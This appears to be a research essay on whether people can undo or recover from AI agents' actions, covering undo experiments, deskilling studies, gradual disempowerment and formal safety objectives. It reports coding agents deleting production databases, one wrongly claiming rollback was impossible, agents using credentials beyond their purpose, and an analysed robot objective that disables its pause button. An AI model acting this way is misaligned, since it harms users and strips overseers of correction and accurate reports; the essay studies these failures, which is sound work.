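The two disagreed most about the tools labeled restorable. Sufi reviewed all 31 and kept that label for one, rating 15 of the others compensable, ten hard to recover and five irreversible. With those ratings, the gate would require approval before an agent used any of 30 tools that it otherwise lets through. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to who can perform the recovery, whether outsiders might see a change, and whether a rating should allow for possible failures.

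The review can't establish which labels are right, because this is a small preprint and its only reviewer is one of its two authors. An AI system proposed 139 of the ratings, which Sufi approved in batches, and at least one of its suggestions missed an option that writes to a file. AI had also helped draft the registry. Still, a label that barely holds up when rechecked is a poor reason to let an agent act without asking.

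### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

Other people may keep using a file after an agent has changed it. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a text file, sometimes followed by a colleague's edit, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored the saved copy of the whole file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file after the agent did. The third merged the versions, removing the agent's edit and keeping later ones where it could. They tested each method on four variants of the file in four situations, making 48 observations, and the results were alike across the variants.

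| Situation | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No undo, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | No undo, colleague's work kept | No undo, colleague's work kept |
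| No copy available | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked |

Whenever a copy existed, restoring it in full brought back the original bytes. A check that measures whether the agent can return to the starting state would count every such restore as a complete success, including the eight observations in which the restore destroyed a colleague's work. A faster agent doesn't solve this, because the longer people have worked on a file since the snapshot, the more work a perfect restore erases.

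The same thing happened in a database. The test created a table, added a row on behalf of someone else, and then deleted the table. This returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. In Git, a system that tracks versions of code, the agent made a commit and a colleague then made another. An attempt to undo the agent's commit removed the colleague's from the branch instead, though the colleague's file stayed on disk.

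The registry treats database updates as irreversible because they take effect as soon as the command finishes. In one test, however, a program that had saved the old values could write them back without disturbing later changes to other rows. The label was therefore correct only for anyone without the saved values.

Recovery can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text in a richer editor. All of these tests were small and artificial, and those with later edits made the changes one after another, so they did not cover problems that could arise when two people save at the same moment.

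### Who has the backup, the credentials and the knowledge

The agents discussed so far could undo more than the people around them, but an agent can also underestimate what can be undone. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, erasing records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). When Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the agent, asked about recovery, it wrongly told him that a rollback would not work.

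The rollback did work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes Lemkin's July 19 post, which said the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin couldn't tell whether the agent had made this up or lacked information about the rollback option. His posts are the main source for the story, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said the company was improving its rollback system.

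If an agent underestimates in this way what it can undo before it acts, a reachability check becomes stricter, because it gives the largest penalty to a deletion that looks permanent. Nobody knows what this agent estimated beforehand, if anything. Its answer was dangerous after the deletion, because a person who believes that the data is gone may never try the backup. Lemkin had access to a backup but had wrong information about whether it would work. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about how AI systems "lie" would have prompted a challenge to the agent's claim.

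According to Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and all of its volume-level backups (copies of the whole storage volume) with a single command in 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had used a credential meant for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete production data.

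The cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the database or its backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The backups did not protect PocketOS because a single credential could be used to delete both them and the database. PocketOS got its data back only because Railway could restore it, which neither PocketOS nor the agent could do.

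In the reverse arrangement, an agent that looks after a company's backups might keep them in a folder only it can open, hold the only working credential and use a restore script nobody else has read. Many of its changes would count as restorable with the agent as principal, but switching it off would leave the staff in the same position as those at the chemical plant. Giving the staff access to the folder and the credential would solve most of the problem, provided they still had the skill to use them.

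### People who never used the agent

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, from chatbots to coding tools. Users who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction. A research director at Meta watched an agent delete messages from her inbox and couldn't stop it with commands from her phone, so she had to get to her computer and end the process there. In Germany, neighbors called the police to unplug a smart speaker that was playing music at full volume in an empty apartment at two in the morning.

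Stopping an agent doesn't restore what it has already changed. By the time the Meta director stopped the agent, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues classed 42 incidents as failures of repair. In one, Google's coding agent Antigravity was supposed to clear a project's temporary files but deleted an entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data mostly failed. Wang and colleagues argue that designers can't just add an undo button later, because undoing an action depends on what the action left intact. Public reports probably overrepresent severe cases, so the counts don't show how common such failures are.

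Some of the people who need a repair have never dealt with the agent. In another of the 42 incidents, an agent removed another member from a gym's waiting list while testing what it could do with the booking system. It then reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The gym's staff might have been able to, but someone would have had to tell them first.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Forty clearly described the tools the agents used and 37 clearly described records of what they did, but only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an outside effect. Another 38 mentioned recovery without enough detail. Retrying a task did not count as recovery, since an agent that has sent the wrong email can make matters worse by sending another. Only one document described a way for someone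 to challenge an action and have it reviewed, and it was about AI design in general rather than a working agent.

These figures come from one main coder and a sample chosen for its technical detail, and companies may have safeguards they don't publish. The gap is still wide, and 30 of the same documents clearly acknowledged that agents can affect third parties.

Shi and DiFranzo want developers to state what can be undone or repaired after each kind of action, "by whom, and within what time". They also want each consequential action to carry an identifier that an affected person can use to find out who is responsible and ask for a correction. A coworker whose record has changed may not know that an agent changed it, and an undo command in the agent's interface doesn't help someone who has never had access to it.

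## Work that people can no longer take back from AI

When an agent takes over a job, people may not miss anything for years, whereas data is gone as soon as an agent deletes a database. The agent could return the job at any time, so a reachability check can pass every step. Meanwhile, the people who used to do the job get out of practice, move on or retire, and it takes longer and longer to manage without the agent. The result is *dependence*, in which people can no longer do or restore something unless the AI system keeps operating.

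Removing the chemical plant's control panel was a single action that somebody could have stopped. Dependence can develop without any such action.

### A job the agent can always hand back

Suppose a bus company has ten planners who write its timetables and driver rosters. An AI agent takes over the work and does it well. At any time while it runs, the agent could hand the work back in two days by exporting the rosters, writing down the rules it follows and restoring the planners' access to the system. The figures in the table are invented.

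| Time since the agent took over | What has changed | Agent's time to hand the work back | Company's time to resume the work without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Planners still check every roster | 2 days | 3 days |
| 6 months | Planners have moved to other duties | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| 2 years | Most of the planners have left | 2 days | 6 months |
| 4 years | The company has dropped its old planning software | 2 days | 1 year |
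| 8 years | Other bus companies have done the same, and nobody teaches the work | 2 days | 3 years |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the agent's own check scores the old arrangement at 0.98 in every row. The same calculation for the company without the agent gives 0.97 at the start, 0.81 after six months, 0.16 after two years and almost 0 after eight years.

The company gets into trouble well before the eighth year. It can perhaps run on old rosters for four weeks before too many drivers have left or changed shifts. Once it needs more than four weeks to resume planning, suddenly losing the agent would leave it without usable rosters. In the table, the company reaches that point between six months and two years, and no particular event signals it. If the time needed to resume planning started at three days and grew by 10 percent a month, it would pass four weeks near the end of the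 second year and reach two and a half years by the end of the fifth.

The company can still stop relying on the agent while the agent cooperates. It could keep the agent running for three years while training new planners, which would be expensive but not dangerous. The company is stuck only if the agent stops, fails or becomes untrustworthy before the new planners are ready.

The agent's score stays at 0.98 partly because the description of the state is too coarse. Under that description, the work counts as returned once the files, access rights and job assignments are back where they were, whether or not anyone can still write a roster. Including the planners' skills in the description would help a great deal. To restore the old arrangement, the agent would then have to train people, and even a brilliant teacher can't turn a recruit into an experienced planner in two days.

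But the check would still evaluate the agent's decisions, and the managers made the ones that mattered. They moved the planners, left vacancies unfilled and dropped the software, while the agent kept writing rosters. A planner who resigns today would do so whether the agent writes today's roster or takes the no-op, so a stepwise inaction baseline gives no penalty. A starting-state baseline would register the resignation, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop planners from resigning.

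The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable. If the agent got every tenth roster wrong, the company would keep planners to check its work, and they would stay in practice. But the company would struggle to justify paying ten people to look for one mistake a year.

### What AI does to the skills of the people who use it

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths, which they then used only on some days. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months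 after.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures. After it arrived, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 procedures they performed without it. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31 percent lower. With the tool switched on, the rate was 25.3 percent, still below the rate before it arrived, although that gap could be due to chance.

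A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall was also largest at the clinics with the highest starting rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

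Budzyń and colleagues could not test whether the skill returns, because the clinics went on using the tool. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used one, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (any growth, including adenomas) of 5 millimeters or more.

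| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up the tool than before using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, fading once the doctors stopped using AI. But the trial did not measure how well its doctors worked without AI during the middle phase, so it is unclear whether they had lost any skill to regain. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, and may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their practice over the average of 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

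The trial puts a rough limit on lasting damage. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower after AI than before it, with a margin of error from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. As far as the two measures can be compared, a permanent loss as large as the one in Poland therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible.

Studies of programming deal mostly with people who have not yet learned the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI help affects software developers learning a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The researchers randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for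 those without it. The gap was widest on finding and explaining errors, which is what people need most when they take over AI-written code. Participants with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39 percent, while two who had it write code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to work, so the gap may reflect differences between the people as much as how they used the assistant.

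This study can't show whether lost skill returns, because the participants had never had the skill and nobody tested them again later. It is relevant instead to where the bus company would find new planners. A doctor with decades of experience probably has more skill to draw on than a junior engineer who never learned to find errors.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes two other experiments, by Liu and colleagues, in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. These people then solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had an assistant. They also gave up more often, so frustration may explain some of the difference.

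In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small game website. One group had an agent that edited their code, and the other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features to their own website without the agent. The agent's users understood their code much less, but they did slightly better at extending it because the agent had left them with more accurate starting code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the starting code, the agent's users did worse.

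That result is mildly encouraging for the bus company. If the agent leaves tidy rosters and clear rules, new planners could make up for some of what the old ones forgot. But the students spent at most 50 minutes with the agent, and all of them had studied programming. None of these studies measures a loss of skill, takes the AI away, and then follows the same people to see how long recovery takes.

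### Hiring people back

An organization that has lost skills can also recover by hiring. Chin and colleagues give the example of the payments company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 people and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, down from eleven. It cut staff and attributed the reduction to AI. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and by 2025 the company had admitted it went too far and started hiring again.

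People reversed Klarna's change in about a year. It probably helped that many people outside the company still knew how to deal with customers. In the last row of the bus company's table, nobody outside the company knows how to write a roster, because every other company made the same decision.

The shortage of skilled workers can begin before the jobs disappear. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to do a job soon, fewer of them train for it and fewer companies pay for the training. Skilled workers then become scarce, which makes AI more necessary and seems to confirm the prediction.

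### Economies, cultures and states that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work and thought. If AI does the work and the thinking, the systems can function without people, and voting and buying also lose much of their influence.

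In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful to somebody. If AI does that work more cheaply, wages shrink and people have less influence over what companies produce.

Culture has had a cruder safeguard, because ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to die out with the communities that held them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could create, spread and act on such ideas, which could then survive without living, healthy followers.

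Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate people and extend political rights. Even dictatorships had to keep their populations alive and working. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think.

A failure in one of these systems makes the others harder to repair. People might want laws to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits lobbying against them. In a milder outcome, people live comfortably while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a harsher one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

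Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system seizes power or deceives anyone. If the bus company went back to human planners, it would have to pay ten salaries that its rivals don't pay. It might go out of business even if it knew exactly how to take the work back. A country could make all its bus companies go back to human planners together, but it would then be competing with other countries.

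The argument is theoretical, and usefulness is not the only thing that protects people. Pensioners in many countries do no paid work but keep their votes and much of their income. However, they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and it is hard to know how well this protection would last if hardly anyone worked.

The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced by the paper, partly because he expected people to own the AI systems. Owners have a right to change course, but so does the bus company, which can cancel its contract with the agent whenever it likes. That right is of little use once canceling would stop the buses. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to follow, and that companies which insist on close oversight will lose business to those that don't.

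*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in this account and in a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and observes that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a serious weakness in a forecast about all of humanity, because a long pause in progress could leave many jobs that only people can do. It matters less for a single job, since the bus company's planners would forget how to write rosters even if the agent never improved again.

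### How capable the AI has to be

The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires AI that can replace people in almost every role. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. By this definition, people can lose control to much less capable AI, "far below the level of superintelligence", and they can lose it without any AI system gaining it. For example, Klarna lost some control when it could no longer give its customers good service, even though its chatbot had not taken over the company.

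The definition of loss of control is so broad that even missing a train counts, which makes the claim easy to satisfy. Chin and colleagues say that such losses have existed for a long time. Their argument shows that designers can't wait until AI surpasses people at everything to worry about dependence, since a tool that only highlights growths on a screen may already affect what doctors can do without it. Because the definition is so broad, the argument does not show that weak AI systems could cause a global catastrophe.

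Chin and colleagues care most about whether people can recover from a failure. They advise organizations to give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and to go back a step when it does worse than whoever did the work before. This advice would have helped Klarna, where the service visibly declined, but not the bus company, where the agent never does worse than the planners and so nothing prompts the managers to go back. Each step is also reversible only for a while. Moving the planners back after a month is easy, but after four years the company would have to reverse several steps at once. Chin and colleagues also recommend a fallback plan for keeping the organization's abilities if it stops using AI, which the bus company needs much more than small steps.

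### Why this differs from relying on electricity

People already depend on many things they could not replace. Hardly anyone could repair a power grid or remove an appendix, and most people are glad they don't have to. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but matches have made them better at lighting fires. Calculators have similarly replaced long multiplication by hand, though schools still teach arithmetic first.

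This is a valid objection to worrying about every lost skill. Giving up a skill does little harm if the replacement is reliable and the old skill rarely matters. The bus company may be better off even if nobody there can write a roster. Whether it is in danger depends on what happens when it needs to change provider or do without one.

The bus company might be able to switch to another AI agent within a week if it can take its data along, just as a household can buy another brand of matches or a patient whose surgeon retires can see a different one. It would then depend on AI in general but not on one agent, which is much safer. But there may be few alternatives. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies held 88 percent of the market for business access to large language models by late 2025. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping data and may have similar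 faults, so a replacement could fail in the same situation as the original.

Matches can't object to a fire and refuse to light. Surgeons and power workers can refuse to work, and sometimes strike, but they need other people as much as other people need them. The surgeon needs electricity and the power worker may need an operation, which limits how far either can push the other. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI could remove this mutual need. An AI model may decline a request, or its maker may withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two models after the US government's order in June 2026. The bus company can offer the provider money, but the provider may have thousands of other customers.

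Electricity companies profit from being needed, which is one reason governments regulate their prices. An AI company likewise earns more from customers who can't leave. Even an agent that doesn't want anything might learn habits that make it harder to replace if its training rewarded it for keeping customers. For example, it might store the rosters in an efficient format that only it can read. A reachability check would not discourage this, because the agent can convert the rosters back in minutes.

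Hospitals depend on electricity, so they keep backup generators. The equivalent for AI would be people who keep doing some of the work themselves, but it is unclear how much they would need to do to maintain their skills. At the Polish clinics, doctors performed nearly half of the colonoscopies without AI in the months after the tool arrived, yet they found fewer adenomas in those procedures than in the ones they had done without AI before it arrived.

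## Checks that measure what people can undo without the agent

Designers could check an AI agent by scoring what people could restore with the agent switched off, much as a hospital tests its backup generators by running on them for a while. Nobody has built exactly this check, but several researchers have written objectives for AI systems that score people's abilities, and parts of that work come close.

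### Replacing the agent's policies with people's

The usual reachability score takes the best policy available to the agent. A human-side score takes the best policy that people could carry out while the agent does nothing:

$$R_H(x;G) = \max_{\pi_H \in \Pi_H} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_{\pi_H}(x;G)}\right]$$

Here *G* is the set of states that the people affected would accept, and Π_H is the set of policies they could carry out themselves. $N_{\pi_H}(x;G)$ is the number of steps they need to get from state *x* to any state in *G*, with the agent taking the no-op throughout. The agent may take an action if

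$$R_H(s_a;G) \ge \min\big(\tau,\; R_H(s_\varnothing;G)\big)$$

where $s_a$ is the state after the action, $s_\varnothing$ is the state after the no-op, and τ is a minimum score that the designer chooses. The second term on the right matters when people are already below the minimum, for example after a fire. A fixed minimum would then block almost everything, including help. With the extra term, the agent may act as long as people can recover at least as well as they could if it did nothing.

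For a given state, giving the agent new abilities leaves $R_H$ unchanged, because it is calculated as if the agent doesn't use them. The score is also at least as high as $R_{\text{off}}$, which covers only what people would do by default. $R_H$ can be higher or lower than the agent's own score, as the robot arm and cabinet examples showed.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues value each task that an agent might receive later at $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N}]$, where *N* is the number of steps the agent's best policy would take. The human-side score uses the same expression, but *N* is the number of steps a person would take without the agent.

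### A library that only its robot can use

Suppose a small library has 20,000 books arranged by subject. A robot could save space by arranging them by size and recording each book's position in its own database. The volunteers who run the library would accept any arrangement that lets them find a requested book within ten minutes. Each step is one day, the discount factor is 0.99, and the minimum score is 0.9, so a recovery that is certain to work may take up to ten days.

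| Plan | Robot's time to restore the old order | Robot's score | Volunteers' time to reach an acceptable state without it | Volunteers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the books alone | 0 days | 1 | 0 days | 1 |
| Arrange by size | 1 day | 0.99 | 40 days | 0.67 |
| Arrange by size and print a list of positions | 1 day | 0.99 | 2 days | 0.98 |

All three plans pass a check on the robot's own reach. The human-side check blocks the second plan, because without the database the volunteers would have to sort the books by hand. A robot that worked twice as fast would raise its own score slightly, but the volunteers would still need 40 days.

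The check allows the third plan even though the volunteers are no better at sorting books than before, because they only need a library they can use, not the old order. If the designer required exact restoration, the check would also block the printed list, and the library would needlessly lose the extra space.

### Raising what people can reach

The best-known measure of a person's ability to affect the world is *empowerment*. In a predictable environment, it is the logarithm of the number of different states that the person could bring about within a set number of steps. Someone who can reach eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits, and someone locked in one room has 0. When outcomes are uncertain, the formula is

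$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

where *A* is a sequence of the person's actions, $S_T$ is the state after *T* steps, and *I* measures how much knowing the actions helps to predict that state. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added a multiple of this quantity to an assistant's ordinary reward, so that it could help people without working out what they wanted.

The first test used a simulated person hemmed in by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. With the person in the middle of the grid, the empowerment assistant succeeded in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal from every square on the grid succeeded in half of them. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further clues. When the goal-inferring assistant had only two candidates to consider,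 one of them correct, it also succeeded every time, in about half as many steps.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. Computing empowerment would have been too slow, so they gave the copilot a bonus for reaching states from which the lander could end up in widely varying positions. People landed successfully in 33 percent of attempts with this copilot and 17 percent with one trained without the bonus. When the bonus was too large, the copilot kept the lander hovering and prevented the pilot from landing.

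Blocks that the assistant has moved stay where they are after it is switched off, so the person can still walk out, but the copilot's steadying effect ends as soon as it stops. Participants flew with one copilot and then the other, so the results don't show how well they would have flown alone afterwards. This kind of objective can therefore help people do more with an assistant while leaving them no better off without it.

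### Scoring the people who come next

In the main version of their method, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues score other people after the agent has left. The agent completes its task, and only then do others use the same space. On its last step, the agent receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

where $r_1$ is its own reward and *s′* is the state it leaves behind. Each *V* gives the reward that somebody could expect to collect from there, and P(V) is the probability that *V* is the right description. The two weights, called caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's rewards count. The people described by *V* can have quite different abilities from the agent, which answers Shah's objection that AUP protects the wrong party's options.

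A variant replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and its value at the start, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the agent could still do some harm and then just enough good to offset it.

They tested the idea in a simulated workshop with a single key. In a version where two agents work at the same time, a first agent that gives no weight to the other's reward keeps the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it once the weight on the second's reward exceeds 1/90. When the weight is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first. This swaps their scores, from −25 and −33 to −33 and −25, and leaves the total unchanged.

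The two-stage version suits a cleaning robot that works while the residents are out, but not an agent that never leaves. It can give the agent a reason not to finish, because the agent receives the penalty for any harm it has done only on its last step. The designer also has to supply the value functions, and the paper doesn't explain how to obtain realistic ones.

The method also assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), a follow-up, keeps this assumption. The method therefore measures what people would do after the agent leaves, which may be less than they could do. It also leaves out anything they might learn or forget in the meantime.

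### Long-term human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give an AI system no task at all. Its only objective is to maintain and increase people's power, which they define for a person *h* in state *s* as

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{2}$$

where $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that the person attains goal *g*. The sum covers a wide range of goals that the person might have, so the system needn't know which ones they do have. Squaring the probabilities favors reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50 percent chance at each of four goals has 0.

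When the system adds up power across people, it gives extra weight to those who have least. Taking away a person's last choice between two options lowers the total by more than empowering one other person who already has that much choice could ever raise it.

In a small test world, a locked door separated a simulated person from the goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This help lasts because the door stays unlocked when the robot is off.

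The formula would not require such help, though. The probabilities in $V_h$ are calculated with the robot following its actual policy, so a person who can rely on the robot to open the door scores about as well as one who has the key. Heitzig and Potham also calculate a more cautious value, in which the person expects the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out in advance, but they use it only to predict how people will behave. A power score based on this value would be at least as strict as one calculated with the robot switched off, provided that doing nothing is among the robot's options.

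Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from axioms and work out what the robot would do with its own pause button. Leaving the button enabled gives people 1 more bit of power, because they can choose whether to press it. Pressing it costs them the robot's help, worth *d* bits. When people have a lot of power either way, the robot leaves the button enabled roughly if

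$$p\,\gamma\,d < 1$$

where *p* is the probability that they press it at any given step. If the robot's help is worth 10 bits, it tolerates a chance of about one in ten. If its help is worth 100 bits, it tolerates only about one in a hundred. In most cases it disables a button that would destroy it.

The chemical plant's problem also arises here, in a system designed to empower people. The more people would lose without the robot, the stronger its reason to stop them from pausing it. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, since the robot resists only when a pause would reduce people's power as measured by the formula. But people who want to pause a robot may well have noticed something missing from its model.

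They suggest an untested remedy in an appendix: the robot should assume that at each step it might break down permanently and do nothing more. A simplified calculation with invented numbers suggests that this could work well. Suppose one plan gives a person 10 bits of power while the robot works and 0 without it, and another gives 8 bits with the robot and 6 without. A robot that ignores breakdowns prefers the first plan. With a 5 percent chance of breakdown, the first plan is worth about 4.3 bits and the second about 7.8, because the objective gives most weight to bad outcomes. This calculation covers a single period and sets the formula's aversion parameters to 1. The designer still has to choose the failure rate, and if it is low enough, the robot would again prefer plans that leave people dependent on it.

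### Putting the off switch ahead of the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from the opposite end, with an agent that people can always stop. The agent has five aims in order of priority:

1. wait for human approval before acting;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. have little impact, measured with a version of AUP;
5. do the task.

Each aim has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on an aim ranked above it. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an agent that follows the best policy under these weights always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes its measured impact.

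A second theorem covers many rounds and agents that create copies of themselves. It limits the probability of failure when the agent has learned its aims imperfectly, but its conditions are very demanding. Each safety margin has to exceed the largest difference that later rewards could make. The margin for low impact is smaller than that aim's own weight, α₄, while the rules for the weights require the four safety weights to total more than 4.5α₄. Later rewards can then make a difference of more than 9α₄γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and the margin can exceed this only if γ is below 0.1. An agent with such a low γ gives little weight to anything beyond its next step. The agent might still behave well at higher values of γ, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

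One term in Nayebi's measure of impact has nearly the same form as the human-side check:

$$\max_{\pi_{env}} \Pr\big[\text{shutdown within } k \text{ steps} \mid \text{agent inactive}\big]$$

The maximum covers everything that the environment, including people, could do while the agent does nothing, but the only outcome it considers is shutdown. If the set of acceptable states replaced shutdown, the term would measure whether people could recover. As it stands, the library's volunteers could approve the new arrangement without thinking about the database, switch the robot off whenever they liked, and then be unable to find anything.

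| Proposal | What it scores | Does the score include the agent's help? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | How many states a person can reach | Yes, in the landing game | Simulations and a study with 20 people |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | Rewards that others can expect | No, if the agent has left | Simulations in small gridworlds |
| Heitzig and Potham | How many goals people can attain, and how reliably | Yes, except for the breakdowns it assumes | Proofs and one small test world |
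| Nayebi | Approval, a working switch, truth and low impact | Not for shutdown; recovery has no score | Proofs |

### What people could do and what they know how to do

Taking the maximum over people's policies can credit them with abilities they don't have. Suppose the robot protects its database with a four-digit code that nobody else knows. One of the volunteers' possible policies is to type the right code immediately, so a literal reading of the formula gives them a nearly perfect score. Π_H should therefore include only policies that people could choose based on what they know. Moldovan and Abbeel similarly required their exploring robot to have a way home that didn't depend on knowing which map was right.

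People also make mistakes, especially when they have many options, and Heitzig and Potham include this in their model. If a person picks the intended option with a reliability set by β, the robot offers about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, where ζ is the exponent on the probabilities. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, it offers about 19, whereas a robot that simply maximized empowerment would offer as many as it could. But Heitzig and Potham warn that an inaccurate model of human behavior could lead to "wishful thinking" about what people can do.

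The agent's capability can still affect the score through this model. If the agent itself searches for ways people could recover, a more capable agent will find more of them, and the score will rise even though nobody has learned anything. One safeguard is to count a recovery route only if people have written it down and tried it.

The designer must also decide what "off" means, which in the library includes whether the database shuts down with the robot. If the volunteers can still open the database, they can find every book immediately and don't need the printed list.

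### Whose ability counts

An action can help one person recover while making recovery harder for someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant helping one user while a bystander moved around the same small grid. In 27 to 96 percent of the 400 layouts they generated, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less influence over events than with an assistant that acted at random.

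The assistant sometimes occupied the square the bystander wanted to reach, and sometimes left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. The highest rate came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could also freeze the bystander for three steps.

Greater capability does not always reduce what other people can do. When the assistant's objective was based on the user's empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56 percent for an assistant that had to stand next to a box to move it to 31 percent for one that could move any box from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that the more capable assistant had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

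They also argue that reachability measures can miss this kind of loss, because a state may remain reachable only with others' help. They instead measure how much the bystander's actions still matter, although this measure is also taken with the assistant running.

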